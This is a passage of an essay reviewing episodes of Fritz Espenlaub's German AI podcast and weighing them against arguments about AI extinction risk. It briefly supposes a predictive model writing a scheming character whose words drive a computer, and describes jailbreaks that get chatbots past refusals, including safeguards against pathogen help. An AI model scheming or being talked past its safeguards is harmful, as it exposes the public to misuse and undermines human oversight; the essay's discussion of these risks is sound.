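A better sceptical argument than "it's only statistics" is that a model that has only learned to predict existing text gains nothing by changing the world, because the text it has to match is already there. Neither money nor its own survival would help it predict that text, so Bostrom's reasoning about subgoals barely applies. This is a good reason to doubt that pre-training alone would produce anything like a paperclip maximizer.

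Companies then train their models on tasks and reward them when the code runs or the user is satisfied. The model still produces one token at a time, but this training favours whatever sequence of tokens completes the task. "It predicts the next word" is then true in roughly the way that "she moves her fingers" is true of a pianist, and nobody can infer from it what the system will try to achieve. Even a purely predictive model can write the lines of a character who schemes, and if its words control a computer, the computer may carry out the scheme.

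This doesn't make next-word prediction evidence of danger, since spam filters also use statistics. To find out whether a particular model is dangerous, people have to test what it does or look at what happens inside it. The episode linked to an article about the second approach, published by 1E9, a German technology platform for which Espenlaub has also worked as a presenter. The article was about Aleph Alpha, a German AI company that hoped to compete with OpenAI by making its models transparent and explainable.

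On 18 June Espenlaub and Schmalzried looked at algorithms that can "supposedly" foretell the future, and had several AIs compete to predict the score of Germany's European Championship match against Hungary. One link led to Chris Anderson's *The End of Theory*, a 2008 Wired essay which argued that with enough data, scientists could rely on correlations and do without theories. Doing without theories is a poor basis for safety, though it may be convenient for weather forecasts. If people trust a system because its predictions have been right so far, but can't explain why, they won't know when it is about to go wrong.

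### Large promises and dangerous knowledge

Espenlaub and Schmalzried asked a more sceptical question on 30 April, in "Wie bringt KI die Forschung voran?" ("How Is AI Advancing Research?"). The description mentions AI's great potential for science and raises the question of whether the "big dreams" that come with it are justified.

The hosts began with the "delve" problem, named after an English word that chatbots overuse and that has spread through scientific writing. They then discussed AI as a research assistant, a tool for studying the rainforest and a way to speed up discovery, and spent six minutes on the future. Their links included AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and a search for new antibiotics. These are impressive, but each does one well-defined job and is far from a machine that can do research in general.

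The distance has shrunk since then, and AI's recent results in mathematics suggest that the dreams were at least partly justified. This matters for the argument about extinction because the promises and the warnings both assume that AI will become very capable. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be good enough to cure most diseases can also doubt that it will be good enough to overpower humanity, but anyone who expects those cures needs a different reason to dismiss the warnings.

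The hosts linked to the Atlantic's 2023 profile of Sam Altman, in which he told the journalist Ross Andersen that he had no exact figure for the chance of an existential calamity but was closer to 0.5% than to 50%. He thought people should take it seriously either way. Even 0.5% is high for a risk of this size, since a 0.5% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive comes to 40 million deaths on average. Andersen had the impression that Altman worried most about AI becoming good at designing pathogens, an ability that also makes it useful for medicine.

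A week later, the episode "Wie knacke ich die KI?" ("How Do I Crack the AI?") covered the related danger of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a chatbot to give answers it would normally refuse. In one chapter, Kilg got a chatbot to promise her 3,000 protein bars. The next chapter, "Fritz und DeepSeek", spends about ten minutes on who decides how AI models answer. The accompanying link is about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and the Tiananmen massacre.

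The hosts then asked whether chatbots should answer every question and linked to a study by the American research institute RAND. RAND had asked teams to plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well, and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. The study used models from 2023, so it offers little reassurance about today's models.

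Refusing to discuss Tiananmen is censorship, while refusing to help with a pathogen is a safeguard, but both are refusals by the software, and the same tricks may defeat either. Someone who is glad that users can get around the censorship has to worry that they can also get around the safeguard. A person who got around it to start a pandemic could cause a catastrophe even if the AI had no goals of its own.

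### Series, workshops and talks

Espenlaub's best-known work outside the podcast is about people who finance and run technology companies. According to a 2026 biography from Berlin's international literature festival, he studied philosophy and economics in Bayreuth and hosted *Die Peter Thiel Story* for the national public radio station Deutschlandfunk. The series has had more than eight million streams and won the 2026 Concordia Award for Press Freedom, according to the biography. The biography also lists a six-part series that followed in 2026, *Die OpenAI Story*, but doesn't give his role in it.

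PulseAugur's short summary, *Podcast explores OpenAI's journey from noble goals to control issues*, describes the series as starting with Altman and Musk's ambition to build AI for the benefit of humanity, and lists ego, compromised ideals and "loss of control" among its themes. In a history of OpenAI, that phrase could refer just as easily to the company as to AI, since the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

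Rausgegangen's *Workshop* announced that he would also teach at a workshop on AI and film, presenting tools that filmmakers can use "sensibly and carefully" and explaining how to recognise AI-generated content and misinformation. Teaching people to spot fakes is a modest, practical answer to Dennett's problem. However, it leaves detection to viewers, while Dennett wanted companies to be responsible for it, and detection gets harder as the fakes improve.

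The closest thing to a general outlook is in *Fritz Espenlaub LIVE*, the University of Kassel's announcement of his keynote at its Campusfest. The talk is titled "It can also be good: How we're building our AI present" in the university's machine translation. According to the announcement, the most important skill for the future is agency, defined as the ability to keep adapting one's plans, solve problems oneself and deal confidently with AI. It describes Espenlaub as encouraging, with the message that "we hold more cards in our hands than many people think".

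The university wrote the announcement, though it presumably reflects what he planned to say. It lists crumbling geopolitical certainties, changing jobs and social media full of synthetic content. Agency is a plausible response to those troubles. Someone whose job disappears can learn another, but personal adaptability would not protect anyone from a superintelligence with the wrong goal. Protection would take laws, technical work or a decision not to build it. The encouraging message could still apply if "we" means voters and governments, who could decide on such measures together, but the announcement is mostly about what individuals can do with their own lives.

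The ten episodes are about a tenth of the 103 on the feed. Espenlaub is not known to have discussed the 2023 letters, Hinton, the *AI 2027* scenario, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares or the incidents of 2026 in any other episode, article or talk.
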